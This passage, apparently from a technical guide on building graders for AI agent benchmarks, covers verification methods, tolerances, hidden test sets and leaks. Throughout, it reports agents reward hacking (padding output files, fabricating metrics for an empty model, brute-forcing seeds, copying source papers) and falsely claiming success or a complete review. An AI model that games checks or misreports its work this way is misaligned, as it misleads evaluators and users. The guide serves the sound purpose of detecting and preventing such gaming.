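Other results need no witness because the grader can test them with random numbers. Freivalds' test, published in 1977, does this for matrix products. Suppose the agent delivers a matrix C that should be the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. The grader proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a vector r of n random zeros and ones.
2. Compute Br, multiply the result by A, and separately compute Cr.
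3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has a nonzero entry D_ij. Component i of Dr is D_ij·r_j plus terms that do not depend on r_j. Whatever those terms add up to, at most one of the two possible values of r_j makes the total zero, so a wrong C passes one round with probability at most 1/2. If each round uses a fresh vector, it passes k rounds with probability at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds.

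The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Ordinary multiplication of two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and one round of the test takes about 3n². For n = 10,000, the multiplication takes a trillion steps, while 20 rounds of the test take six billion, about 170 times fewer. The grader must draw the vectors after the agent has stopped, because an agent that knew them could construct a wrong matrix that passes. With decimal numbers, rounding makes A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right, so the grader needs a tolerance.

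### Recomputing only a sample

If no such shortcut exists and each row is expensive to recompute, the grader can check a random sample. The chance of missing every error depends on how common the errors are. Suppose 1% of the rows in a large table are wrong. A random row is correct with probability 0.99, so a sample of 300 rows contains no error with probability

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. In general, a sample of about 3/p rows misses every error with a probability of about 5% when a share p of the rows is wrong. An author who wants to catch errors in one row out of 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 rows.

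A random sample often misses rare errors. A sample of 300 entries would almost certainly miss one wrong entry among the 100 million in a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix, whereas each round of Freivalds' test has at least an even chance of catching it, because every entry is included in the sums. This matters for agents because their errors tend to have a common cause. An agent may mishandle only the records of requests that run past midnight. If those make up one in 1,000 records, a random sample of 300 rows has a 74% chance of containing none. The task author can guard against this by also drawing, say, 50 rows from each unusual group.

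Some checks should still cover the whole table. A sample of the delivered rows can't show that other rows are missing, so the grader should compare the full list of record IDs, which usually takes little compute. The grader should also draw the sample only after the agent has stopped, and save the seed. Without the seed, a second grading of the same file could give a different verdict that nobody can explain.

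### Canonical forms and tolerances

Whatever the method, the grader finally compares two values, and the same correct value can be written in different ways. Anthropic counts this among the main weaknesses of graders written as code, which are fast, cheap and reproducible but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. The usual remedy is to convert both values to a canonical form, one agreed way of writing each value, before comparing them. Zanoli and colleagues changed ELT-Bench's comparison script to handle five kinds of difference. The examples in the table are invented.

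| Difference | Two forms of the same result | What the grader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Truth values | `true` and `1` | Convert both to one form |
| Missing values | `NULL` and an empty field | Treat them as equal |
| Percentages | 25% and 0.25 | Convert both to fractions |
| Decimal numbers | 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004 | Allow a small tolerance |
| Order | The same entries in another order | Sort both before comparing |

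Converting output to a canonical form matters most before computing a checksum, because even an extra space would change the checksum. But every conversion leaves the grader unable to detect some kind of error. A grader that sorts the rows can't test whether the agent sorted them, so Thaman's sorting task requires the exact order. A grader that accepts both 25 and 0.25 can't detect when an agent has confused the units.

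Rounding does not make decimal numbers safe for a checksum. Two programs may compute 0.04999999 and 0.05000001 for the same quantity. Rounded to one decimal place, these become 0.0 and 0.1, and the checksums differ. The grader should compare such columns number by number. A common rule accepts a delivered value x for an expected value y if

|x − y| ≤ a + r·|y|

Here a is an absolute tolerance, which matters when y is close to zero, and r is a relative tolerance, which scales with the size of y.

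To choose a tolerance, the task author can measure how much correct solutions differ, for example across machines and library versions, and how much a typical mistake changes the result. Suppose correct solutions for a standard deviation differ by less than one part in a million. A common mistake, dividing by the number of values n instead of the required n − 1, changes the result by 0.5% when there are 100 values. A relative tolerance of one in 100,000 accepts the correct solutions and rejects the mistake. If correct solutions can differ by as much as a mistake changes the result, as happened in Bercovich's word-vector task, no tolerance will work and the author has to change the task.

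The ELT-Bench results show how much these details can matter. Zanoli and colleagues attributed 33.0% of the 660 rejected columns to faults in the benchmark and the rest to the agent. These faults affected 82.7% of the 81 tasks they examined. A table passes only if all its columns match, so one bad column can fail an otherwise correct table. With the new comparison script and without the 30 unreliable columns, the same agent and model passed 66 of 203 tables (32.51%) instead of 46 (22.66%).

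One engineer made most of the attributions. Three others classified a sample of 50 columns and agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. A more serious limitation is that the audit covered only rejected columns. It could reveal false fails but not false passes, so the corrected score may still include some tables that should have failed. Zanoli and colleagues also left ambiguous column descriptions in place because they think agents should be able to handle ambiguity. Testing this is fair, but when the grader accepts only one reading of an ambiguous description, passing depends partly on luck.

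Something similar happened with CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce the results of published research. According to its leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a different agent harness, and better still after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. The maintainers then declared the benchmark solved.

### Extra answers and unreadable output

Graders that are too lenient often look for the right answer without checking what else the agent delivered. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must count the tokens (the units into which a language model splits text) in a dataset and write the count to a file. The test checked only that the expected number appeared somewhere in the file. Houlamy and colleagues' attacker wrote a file containing every number below ten million and passed.

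The author may have wanted to avoid failing an agent that wrote a short sentence around the number. A safer solution is to require a file containing a single whole number and reject anything else. The grader can still ignore commas between thousands without creating a new way to cheat.

Lists need a similar limit on extra entries. When the task is to extract trace IDs from a log, Thaman's grader requires every correct ID and allows only a few extra ones. If it allowed any number, an agent could pass by submitting every ID in the log. In a Terminal-Bench task about recovering the contents of a damaged database, the attacker passed by submitting thousands of guessed rows without opening the database. If the definition of a correct entry is exact, the author can allow no extras. A small allowance is useful for borderline cases, such as requests at the edge of a time window.

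A grader should fail any output it cannot read. Programmers call this failing closed, and it is easy to get wrong. One Terminal-Bench test checked the values in the result files only if those files existed, so the attacker passed by delivering none. On one DeepSWE task, the original grader passed several ordinary attempts even though its tests had crashed on them. A numeric check can also fail open if the agent delivers NaN ("not a number"), because in most programming languages any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false. A grader that fails the agent when the difference is greater than the tolerance will therefore accept NaN. It should instead pass the agent only when the difference is within the tolerance.

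The file format needs the same care. For example, a JSON file can contain the same field twice, and many programs silently keep the last value, so Thaman's rules flag duplicate and missing fields as possible reward hacking. Houlamy and colleagues limit the size of the output and accept only fields declared in advance. They added a memory limit after one of their graders had used a number from the agent's output to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could crash the machine.

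Strict parsing will sometimes fail good work because of a formatting error. Task authors can reduce this risk by giving the agent a small program that checks the format of its files but contains no expected values. They should also separate the agent's errors from failures in their own infrastructure. In Houlamy and colleagues' system, a crash or timeout in the submitted code counts as a failure, but if the container software breaks down, the attempt is invalid and gets no verdict.

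## What to do with the numbers an agent reports

Thaman gives a reconstructed example of the kind of run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero got an empty model file past the checker. The agent completes the preprocessing, skips the training, and reports a precision of 0.847, a recall of 0.812 and an F1 of 0.829. A checker that tested the report for internal consistency would have accepted it too, since the harmonic mean of 0.847 and 0.812 is 0.829. A grader that tries to run the model would detect the problem immediately because the model file is empty.

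An agent can also report a wrong number without inventing it. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict the outcomes of comparisons between chatbots. Its code stored the outcomes as names, but its scoring step expected the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Because of this bug, the agent reported a log-loss of 0.0 for an unremarkable model, which would mean that the model had predicted every outcome correctly with complete certainty. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, where no run produced the number, from misattribution, where a run did produce it but the report assigns it to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Accurate numbers can also mislead. In one earlier study that the paper cites, agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, with little or no mention of the selection.

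### Ranking and level

At Meta, the judge that read only the agents' accounts of their work passed far more attempts than the one that compared the code. Yet its mean scores for four Claude models on about 50 tasks still put the models in the expected order in all five pairs that Shahidi and colleagues compared. (They had left two models of similar strength unranked against each other, hence five pairs and not six.)

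This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Of the 24 possible orders of four models, two satisfy all five pairs, so a random order has a 1 in 12 chance of satisfying them. The models also share a developer and may describe their work in similar ways. Both judges were language models, so the experiment doesn't compare reports with recomputed results. In a separate demonstration, the researchers instructed an agent to make no edits and then claim success. A grader that could see the work passed none of these attempts, compared with 76% of attempts without the instruction. A grader that saw only the agent's reports would have had little reason to fail the attempts with no edits.

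False claims of success are common without any such instruction. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with their results on 97 long professional tasks. It reran each task's grader on the saved output so that errors in the recorded scores would not count against the agents. Among older models, the number of tasks with a confirmed false completion claim ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test is strict, because partly correct work counts as a failure. About half of Sonnet 4.6's false claims had no concrete defect behind them. Typically, the agent wrote that all checks had passed although its own figures were below the required level. Newer models made fewer false claims, with four for Claude Sonnet 5.5, six for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13 for Grok 4.7. These results don't show that any agent knew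 its claim was false.

For the third measurement, each model in *OWE-Bench* read the log of its own finished run and forecast the hidden score, giving a median and an 80% interval. All fourteen models were too optimistic, by 13 to 40 points each and 21 points on average. The true score fell within the 80% interval in only 55% of runs and below it in 44%. In half of the runs, the model had named a risk that its work would not generalize, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off.

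The forecasts still contained useful information. The researchers compared ways of picking one of the eight attempts each model made at each task. Picking the attempt with the highest forecast achieved 41% of the maximum possible gain over a random pick, and picking by the score on the development cases achieved 50%.

So reported scores can help rank work even when the scores themselves are wrong. If every report were too high by the same amount, the order would not change. That is roughly plausible for several attempts by one model at one task, which is what the *OWE-Bench* test compared, but much less plausible across models. If one agent overstates its score by 40 points and another by 13, the first gains 27 points on the second, more than the 10.4 points that separate the top two models on the *OWE-Bench* leaderboard.

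Picking the run with the best reported score is also riskier than ranking many runs by their reported scores, because the best score may have the largest error. A search that relied on reported scores would have chosen the model with the reported log-loss of 0.0 over every model whose score was reported accurately. A benchmark author can reasonably use reports to decide which runs to inspect first, but shouldn't use them to set scores or compare models on a leaderboard.

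### Three policies

An author who recomputes the result can still treat the agent's own figures in different ways.

| Policy | What it measures | When a mismatch should fail the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the report | The quality of the delivered work | Never |
| Use it as a consistency check | Whether the report fits the delivered work | When the specification requires the number and the agent had everything needed to compute it |
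| Score its accuracy separately | How far a reader can rely on the agent's account | Never, but it lowers the separate score |

The best default is to ignore the agent's reported numbers when scoring. The empty model fails, an inflated F1 gets no credit, and a good model still passes if its summary contains a mistake. Thaman does nearly this for program speed, counting only the grader's timings and using the agent's own as a check. But a run that fails and admits it gets the same score as one that fails and claims success. The difference matters to people who use the agent for real work, since they usually have the report and no grader.

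A consistency check can recover some of this information if it compares scores on the same records. In the invented example, the agent reported an F1 of 0.91 and the grader measured 0.74 on hidden records. The grader should also run the model on the development records that the agent used. If the model scores 0.91 there, the report was accurate and the model does worse on new data. If it scores 0.80, the report does not describe the delivered model, and the harness's log may show where 0.91 came from. If an earlier command printed that figure, the agent may have retrained the model and forgotten to update the report. If the figure is not in the log, the agent may have invented it. In either case, the grader should flag the run for human review and base the grade on 0.74. Failing a good model over an outdated figure would be a false fail, unless the task required an accurate report.

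Sometimes the number an agent reports is itself the result. When an agent in Thaman's data pipeline counts violations of the data contract, it has all the records and rules, so a wrong count should fail. The same applies to the figures required in the final report of the reconstruction family.

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the third policy. Agents install the software needed to run code from 44 research projects, then fill in a structured report. Hidden tests check whether the reported file paths exist, the software versions are right, and the claimed capabilities, such as running on several graphics processors, work. An agent based on GPT-5.1-Codex made four false statements in total, and three others made 16 to 20 each. Nearly all were claims that something worked when it didn't. The agents often inferred this from an error-free installation instead of running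 the code.

The low count for GPT-5.1-Codex is less impressive than it looks because the agent often left a field blank when it was uncertain, and the benchmark counts only false claims of success. Its installations passed the GPU access test in 79.5% of projects, against 90.9 to 93.2% for the other agents. With this scoring, an agent could get a perfect report score by leaving every field blank. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of robot manipulation, guards against this by requiring each agent to end with a yes-or-no claim of success and separately counting false claims of success, false claims of failure and missing claims.

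The author also has to choose a denominator for false claims of success. An agent that solves every task has no opportunity to make one, so raw counts favor strong agents. On 64 Terminal-Bench tasks, Sediqin and colleagues confirmed 32 false claims for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed 51 tasks, and 14 for Claude Fable 5.1, which failed 24. As a share of failures, the rates are similar, at 63% and 58%, although the raw counts make Fable look far more honest. Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 25% of its failures, down from 47% for Opus 5.

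A separate report score can also cover claims about how the agent worked, which recomputing the result does not test. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked the logs to see which files they had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a complete review. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

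The log shows which files an agent opened, but a person or a language model still has to decide what the report claims. Smyth and colleagues used a language model for this. Structured fields, like those in *ResearchEnvBench*, leave much less uncertainty about what is being claimed. Whatever the format, the report score should stay separate from the task score, because adding them together can let a candid report make up for poor work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the report on a successful task may still misdescribe what the agent observed or what its files contain.

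### When the agent cannot compute the number

Step 5 of Thaman's data pipeline seems to require a match that an honest agent can't guarantee. The agent must report the trained model's metrics, and they must match the values the grader recomputes on a hidden split. Thaman describes this as the first step in the family that the agent "cannot privately verify". The listed inputs are the trained model and a schema for the report. Without the hidden records and their labels, the agent can only estimate the metrics from other data.

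Whether this fails honest agents in practice depends on the tolerance. Thaman's general grading rules allow a tolerance, but the description of this step doesn't say how large it is. We can't tell from the models' overall success rates of 76 to 88% either, because this is one step out of 24. The step on adversarial inputs in the performance family may have the same fault, because the agent gets a description of the inputs and its report has to match the results on a hidden set.

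A small calculation shows how much the tolerance matters. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 90%. The agent measures it on 1,000 records it kept aside, and the grader measures it on 1,000 hidden records of the same kind. Each measurement has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

and the difference between the two has a standard error √2 times as large, about 0.013. With a tolerance of 0.01, a careful and honest agent would fail about 46% of the time. A tolerance of 0.05 would almost never fail it, but would also accept many guesses. If the hidden records are harder than the agent's own, even 0.05 may be too strict. In *OWE-Bench*, hidden scores were 18 points below development scores on average.

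Such a rule also gives agents a reason to cheat, since the surest way to match the hidden metrics is to find the hidden data. Thaman found that reward hacking rises sharply once a chain includes step 5. Requiring a match can't be the main reason, because the rise appears in all four families, and step 5 of log forensics requires a script but no metrics. The requirement may still have increased reward hacking in the data pipeline.

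The simplest remedy is to drop the match requirement and grade the model on its recomputed metrics, against a pass mark stated in the specification. In Thaman's pipeline this would leave the agent nothing to do in step 5, so the author would merge that step with the training step. An author who wants to keep a report can ask for the metrics on a named file of labeled development records. The grader then runs the delivered model on the same file. This removes sampling error, so the grader can require a close match, which accurate figures would pass and invented ones would fail. This second approach seems best for most tasks.

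Another remedy is to give the agent the hidden records without their labels. The agent delivers a prediction for each record, and the grader checks that the predictions come from the delivered model and computes F1 itself. The agent still cannot know its F1, so the specification should ask only for figures it can compute without the labels, such as the number of records flagged. However, the records are no longer hidden, so an agent that can read logs may label them itself and train on them.

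The author can also ask the agent for a forecast with an interval, if the benchmark is meant to measure the agent's judgment as well as its work. The agent should make the forecast when it submits. *OWE-Bench* collected its forecasts afterwards, from the logs, and lists this as a limitation. A missed interval should never fail a task, because even a calibrated agent misses an 80% interval one time in five on average. Over many runs, however, misses can reveal poor calibration. *OWE-Bench* found a hit rate of 55%, and a calibrated agent would have only about a 1% chance of a rate that low in 20 independent runs (11 or fewer hits).

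Counting hits alone would reward an agent for always answering "between 0 and 1". Statisticians avoid this with the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the interval. For an 80% interval from l to u and a true value x, it is

S = (u − l) + 10 · max(0, l − x) + 10 · max(0, x − u)

and lower is better. Raising l slightly saves that much width but costs ten times as much whenever x lies below l. The two effects balance when the probability of x lying below l is 10%, and the same holds for values above u. An agent therefore gets its best expected score by stating the 80% interval it actually believes, with 10% on either side. If the true F1 is 0.74, an interval from 0.70 to 0.90 scores 0.20. An interval from 0 to 1 scores 1.00, and an overconfident one from 0.88 to 0.94 scores 0.06 + 10 × 0.14 = 1.46.

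## Choosing and protecting the hidden test cases

When a classifier scores 0.91 on the agent's development cases and 0.74 on the grader's hidden cases, part of the difference may come from how the task's author chose the hidden cases. The author can draw them from the same source as the development cases, for example by setting aside a random fifth of the logs. The author can also deliberately choose different cases, such as logs from a service whose logs the agent never had.

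With a random split, an honest solution should score about the same on the visible and hidden cases, so a large drop suggests that the agent fitted its solution too closely to the visible ones. But a random split also copies any shortcut, such as a leftover column that encodes the label, into the hidden set. Making the hidden cases deliberately different, such as by taking them from a new service, breaks many of these shortcuts. It also tests how the classifier will do on future logs, which is what its users mostly care about. However, a drop is then harder to interpret, because the agent may have fitted the visible cases too closely or the new service's faults may be harder to spot.

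An author with enough data can hide records from both the same services and a new service, and report the scores separately. Suppose a classifier scores 0.91 on the development records, 0.89 on hidden records from the same services and 0.74 on records from a new service. The agent has hardly overfitted to the development records, but its classifier does not generalize to the new service. A single mixed hidden set would give a score between 0.74 and 0.89, and nobody could tell from it whether the agent had overfitted or the classifier had failed to generalize to the new service.

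### What the agent should have expected

Hidden cases that differ from the provided data by design are fair only if a competent engineer would expect them from the task description. *OWE-Bench* follows this rule. One of its tasks asks for a method that detects bearing faults from vibrations and works on unseen machines, and the hidden cases come from machines that are missing from the provided data.

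*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check each feature alone, and the hidden tests combine them. For a database, for example, the agent can see separate tests for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test uses all three in one query. The specification says that users will combine features, and a reference implementation passes both sets of tests, so the hidden tests add no new requirement. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but many of their programs did much worse on the hidden ones. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference implementation had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000.

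Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, which uses the term loosely. One agent did cheat by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But an agent can also produce the gap without trying to game the tests, by building features that work separately but fail together, so the gap alone doesn't show which happened.

Task authors can check whether the hidden cases are fair by asking two engineers to read only the description and list the conditions they would test. If neither lists a condition that appears in the hidden cases, the author should add it to the description or drop those cases. The description should give the range of conditions, not the individual cases. In an *OWE-Bench* task on a data store, Claude Opus 5.5 lost points because it never ran a full-size test of an unusual case in which the first batch had a million rows. Stating the largest possible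 batch size in the description would make this case fair, while still leaving the agent to work out that the first batch could be that large.

### The gap in *OWE-Bench*

*OWE-Bench* reports the most detailed measurements of how much hidden cases change scores. Fourteen models each attempted 26 engineering tasks eight times, for 2,912 runs, with 4 to 18 hours per task. When an agent submits, the harness freezes the files that the task names as deliverables, and an isolated grader scores them offline. The agent can never query this grader.

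The researchers then scored the same frozen files on the provided cases with the same formula, which sets the starting solution at 0 and the estimated ceiling at 100. They could do this for 21 tasks. In four others, the deliverable is itself a forecast for the hidden cases, so it can't be scored on the provided ones, and in one the extra grading would have cost too much.

The average score was 17.6 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones (95% interval 16.0 to 19.3). The table groups the tasks by how their provided cases relate to the hidden ones, with medians and ranges calculated from the published figures for each task.

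| Provided cases | Tasks | Average gap | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn like the hidden cases | 9 | 10.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 to 54.3 |
| Supplied with their answers | 4 | 20.9 | 19.3 | 10.3 to 34.9 |
| Different from the hidden cases by design | 8 | 23.8 | 14.0 | −2.6 to 69.9 |

A few tasks dominate these averages. In the first row, two software tasks account for more than 80% of the total gap, and five of the nine tasks have gaps of at most 3.1 points. In the third row, the bearing task and a task on satellite images of new regions have gaps of 67 and 70 points. Without them, the average falls to 9.0, below the first row's average. So the data don't show that a deliberate difference usually produces a larger gap, though it can produce a very large one when the agent has nothing similar to practise on. On the bearing task, every submission had a perfect development score, so that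 score couldn't even help choose between attempts.

The gap between scores on the provided and hidden cases rarely changed the order of the models, whose ranks on the two sets had a correlation of 0.96. The exception was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whose gap was 35 points, compared with 10 to 22 for the other thirteen models. It ranked eighth on the hidden cases, but a leaderboard based on the provided ones would have placed it fifth, rewarding it for fitting its examples. Most of this rise came from three computer-aided design tasks. In one, Argon's best attempt rebuilt both example parts perfectly from their drawings but scored 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

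The agents already did a lot of checking, and in 89% of runs they estimated their own score. To test whether more checking would close the gap, the researchers took 192 finished submissions on two tasks and gave a new run of the same model one more hour to improve each. They did this twice per submission, once with a neutral instruction and once with an instruction to compare every change with the current version on the provided cases and keep the original if nothing was better. Agents given the second instruction resubmitted the original in 18% of runs, compared with 3% under the neutral instruction, but the average hidden score was no better (a difference of −0.1 points, with an interval of −1.8 to 1.7). In 80 of the 92 continuations where the hidden score fell, the development score had held steady or risen, so the agent had no warning.

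When the researchers disabled the self-checks in 16 design programs written by GPT-6.1 Sol, hidden scores fell by 0.26 and development scores by 0.47, on a scale of 0 to 1. The checks therefore helped on the hidden cases, but they helped more on the cases the agent already had. Agents seem to need different test cases more than additional checks. A task author who wants to measure whether agents can invent such cases should not supply them.

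A gap alone does not prove overfitting, since the hidden cases may be harder for everyone. If the author has a reference solution, its gap can serve as a control. On a task about designing concrete buildings, the agents' gap exceeded the best-known designs' gap by 0.107 on the task's scale, and about half of this excess was related to building size. Scoring the reference solution on both sets usually takes very little work, and an author who publishes the agents' gap should publish the reference solution's gap with it.

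### Planting a shortcut in the visible data

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, put shortcuts into the data that agents could see and removed them from the hidden data. Their three prediction tasks use synthetic tables:

- In the first, every record belongs to an entity such as a device, and each device has a fixed offset that the other columns do not predict. The visible test records come from the same devices as the training records, so an agent can look up each offset by averaging the device's earlier values. The hidden records come from new devices.
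- In the second, every visible test record has near-copies in the training data with the same target value. The hidden records have none.
- In the third, the labels are coin flips. There is nothing to learn, and no honest method can reliably beat 50%.

Two language models judged the runs of seven agents and classified 57.1% as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. An explicit warning against such shortcuts lowered the overall rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. For runs classified as reward hacking on the first two tasks, the typical prediction error was higher on the hidden data by a median of 1.005, compared with 0.012 for the other runs. However, the judges saw the hidden scores before deciding, so this difference does not independently confirm their verdicts.

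The first task is debatable evidence of reward hacking. Averaging a device's past values is an ordinary technique, and a sensible one if the model will serve the same devices. Without the warning, the only stated goal was the best score on the visible test data, and nothing in the instructions suggested that the model would face new devices. The runs with the warning are better evidence. In those runs, the agent was told that overlap between entities was a problem, and more than half still failed the judges' test.

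Task authors can use this design without a judge and get a cleaner comparison. In the log task, the author could leave in a column of repair-ticket numbers, which staff filled in only after finding a fault. The grader would run the classifier twice on the same hidden records, once with the column intact and once with its values shuffled. Since nothing else differs, a drop in F1 shows how much the classifier relies on the column. If the specification states that the classifier will run before anyone has filed a ticket, the shuffled run is also the fair one to score.

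### How many hidden cases a score needs

If an agent solves each case with probability p, its measured accuracy on n independent cases has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 hidden cases and a true accuracy of 80%, this is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

or 4 points. About 95% of measured scores would fall between 72% and 88%. To halve the error, the author needs four times as many cases.

The cases must also be independent. A hundred records from ten logs, with ten records each, contain less information if an agent that misreads one record of a log tends to misread the others. If results within a log have a correlation of 0.3, the 100 records are worth

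100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 27

independent ones, and the standard error rises to 7.7 points. It is therefore usually better to take fewer records from more logs.

A comparison between two agents is more precise when both work on the same cases, because the cases that both solve or both fail cancel out. Suppose agent A solves 80 of 100 cases and agent B solves 84. If they worked on separate sets, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 5.4 points. The standard error falls to 3.1 points if they worked on the same set and B solved seven cases that A failed, while A solved three that B failed. This still doesn't establish that B is better, but the added precision requires no extra runs.

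Picking the best of several scores adds a different kind of error. Suppose someone scores 20 submissions on the same 100 cases, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and keeps the highest score. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner's score is too high by about

1.87 × 4 ≈ 7.5 points

and the winner appears to solve 87.5% of cases without being any better than the rest.

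| Hidden cases | Standard error (points) | Inflation, best of 20 | Inflation, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The real inflation is often smaller, since several submissions by one agent tend to fail the same cases. A correlation of 0.75 between their errors halves the inflation. Selection can also inflate a score without any feedback to the agent, as when a developer tries 20 versions of a harness and publishes the best result. In either case, scoring the winner once more on hidden cases that were not used in the selection corrects the problem.

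### Why repeated feedback wears out a hidden set

An agent that sees a score after each submission can do more than keep the best one. It can combine what the scores reveal. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack on a hidden set of yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many lists of random answers and note each score.
2. Discard the lists that scored below 50%.
3. For each case, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.

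Each remaining list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 100 hidden cases and 100 submissions, the best single list would score about 62%, while the combined list would score roughly 70%. On new cases, the combined list would score 50%, because it contains no knowledge of the subject. Blum and Hardt show that the amount by which an attacker inflates a score can grow with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden cases. If someone only picks the best from a fixed set of submissions, the inflation grows much more slowly, with √(log k / n).

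Honest work can have the same effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst who had 10,000 columns of random numbers and random labels. The analyst kept columns that seemed related to the label in both the training data and a separate set of 10,000 records, then built a classifier from the best 500. Its measured accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The second set had become training data because the analyst used it to choose columns, even though checking them against separate data looks like good practice.

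Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only when it beats the agent's previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points and a previous best of 80%, the Ladder reports 80% for a submission that scores 83%, and 85% for one that scores 86%. Submitting random lists of answers reveals very little, because few of them beat the previous best. With k and n as before, the worst-case error grows only with the cube root of (log k)/n, so even a very large number of submissions adds limited error.

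A second version sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the best so far. In the comparison of agents A and B, that would be about 3 points, so a gain of 4 points would count. Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. They also suggest that contestants often do little harm to a hidden set because anyone who uses the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their last is in effect following the Ladder. This may help explain why Roelofs and colleagues found only mild overfitting on Kaggle.

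The Ladder is weaker against someone with many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of hidden cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. This matters for agents because a developer can start a hundred runs, each compared only with its own previous best score. Benchmark authors should count submissions per developer, not per run.

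Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. When the agent asks about a solution, the program compares its development score with its hidden score. If the two are close, the program returns the development score, so the agent learns only that the two scores are close. Otherwise, it returns the hidden score plus random noise and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget is gone, the program stops answering. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

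The method can answer very many questions as long as few of them expose overfitting. The number that do can grow at most with the square of the size of the hidden set, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out. The formula in the proof requires more than a million hidden cases for 20 questions, a tolerance of 10 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget. The simulation shows that far fewer can be enough in practice, but an author with 100 cases cannot rely on the theorem.

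For most recomputing graders, the best choice is to give no feedback from the hidden cases, as in *OWE-Bench*. Some benchmarks need feedback because they measure how well agents learn from it. In *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance, agents work on each of 134 tasks for at least 12 hours and can submit to a separate judge container, with queues and waiting times between submissions. Its scores therefore combine what agents learn about the task with what they learn about the judge. A benchmark author can separate the two as Kaggle does, by using one set of hidden cases for feedback and another for the final score, though this makes each set smaller.

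### How hidden information leaks

An agent can learn about hidden cases without opening a hidden file. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 saved runs from 15 benchmarks for information or control that made a shortcut possible. It found leaks through published answers and predictable generators, as well as isolation problems such as files within the agent's reach and faults in the scoring code. It also cites leaks through feedback, which *EdgeBench* had reported.

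If an author builds hidden cases from published material, such as a public collection of logs, an agent may find the answers online and copy them. On Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions, an automated judge flagged misleading scores in 331 of 494 passing runs, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. Runs that closely matched the paper averaged 0.850, and the others 0.403. In a check against 53 hand-labeled runs, the judge flagged 31, 29 of them correctly, and missed nine of the 38 runs with misleading scores. Searching the web may be legitimate, but the score then measures search rather than scientific reasoning.

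Metadata such as file names, record numbers, row order and timestamps can reveal answers. In a task from SWE-Bench Pro, the agent found the original repair through public information about code changes. In the log task, the author might sort the records by label before numbering them, which would give all the faulty ones high numbers. The author can test for leaks by training a small model on the metadata alone and checking whether it predicts the answers better than chance.

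An agent can exploit a predictable test generator. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. The program's random seed was a visible setting, so the agent tried about 200,000 seeds until one reproduced the first round, then picked the best option every time. In another test, the agent had to work out which variables cause which, and the generator always listed causes before effects. Exploiting this order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639. The researchers constructed these tests, so the results show that such leaks can be exploited but not how often agents find them. Shao and colleagues also cite a real case from *EdgeBench*, whose developers saw agents overfit to seeds that the judge reused.

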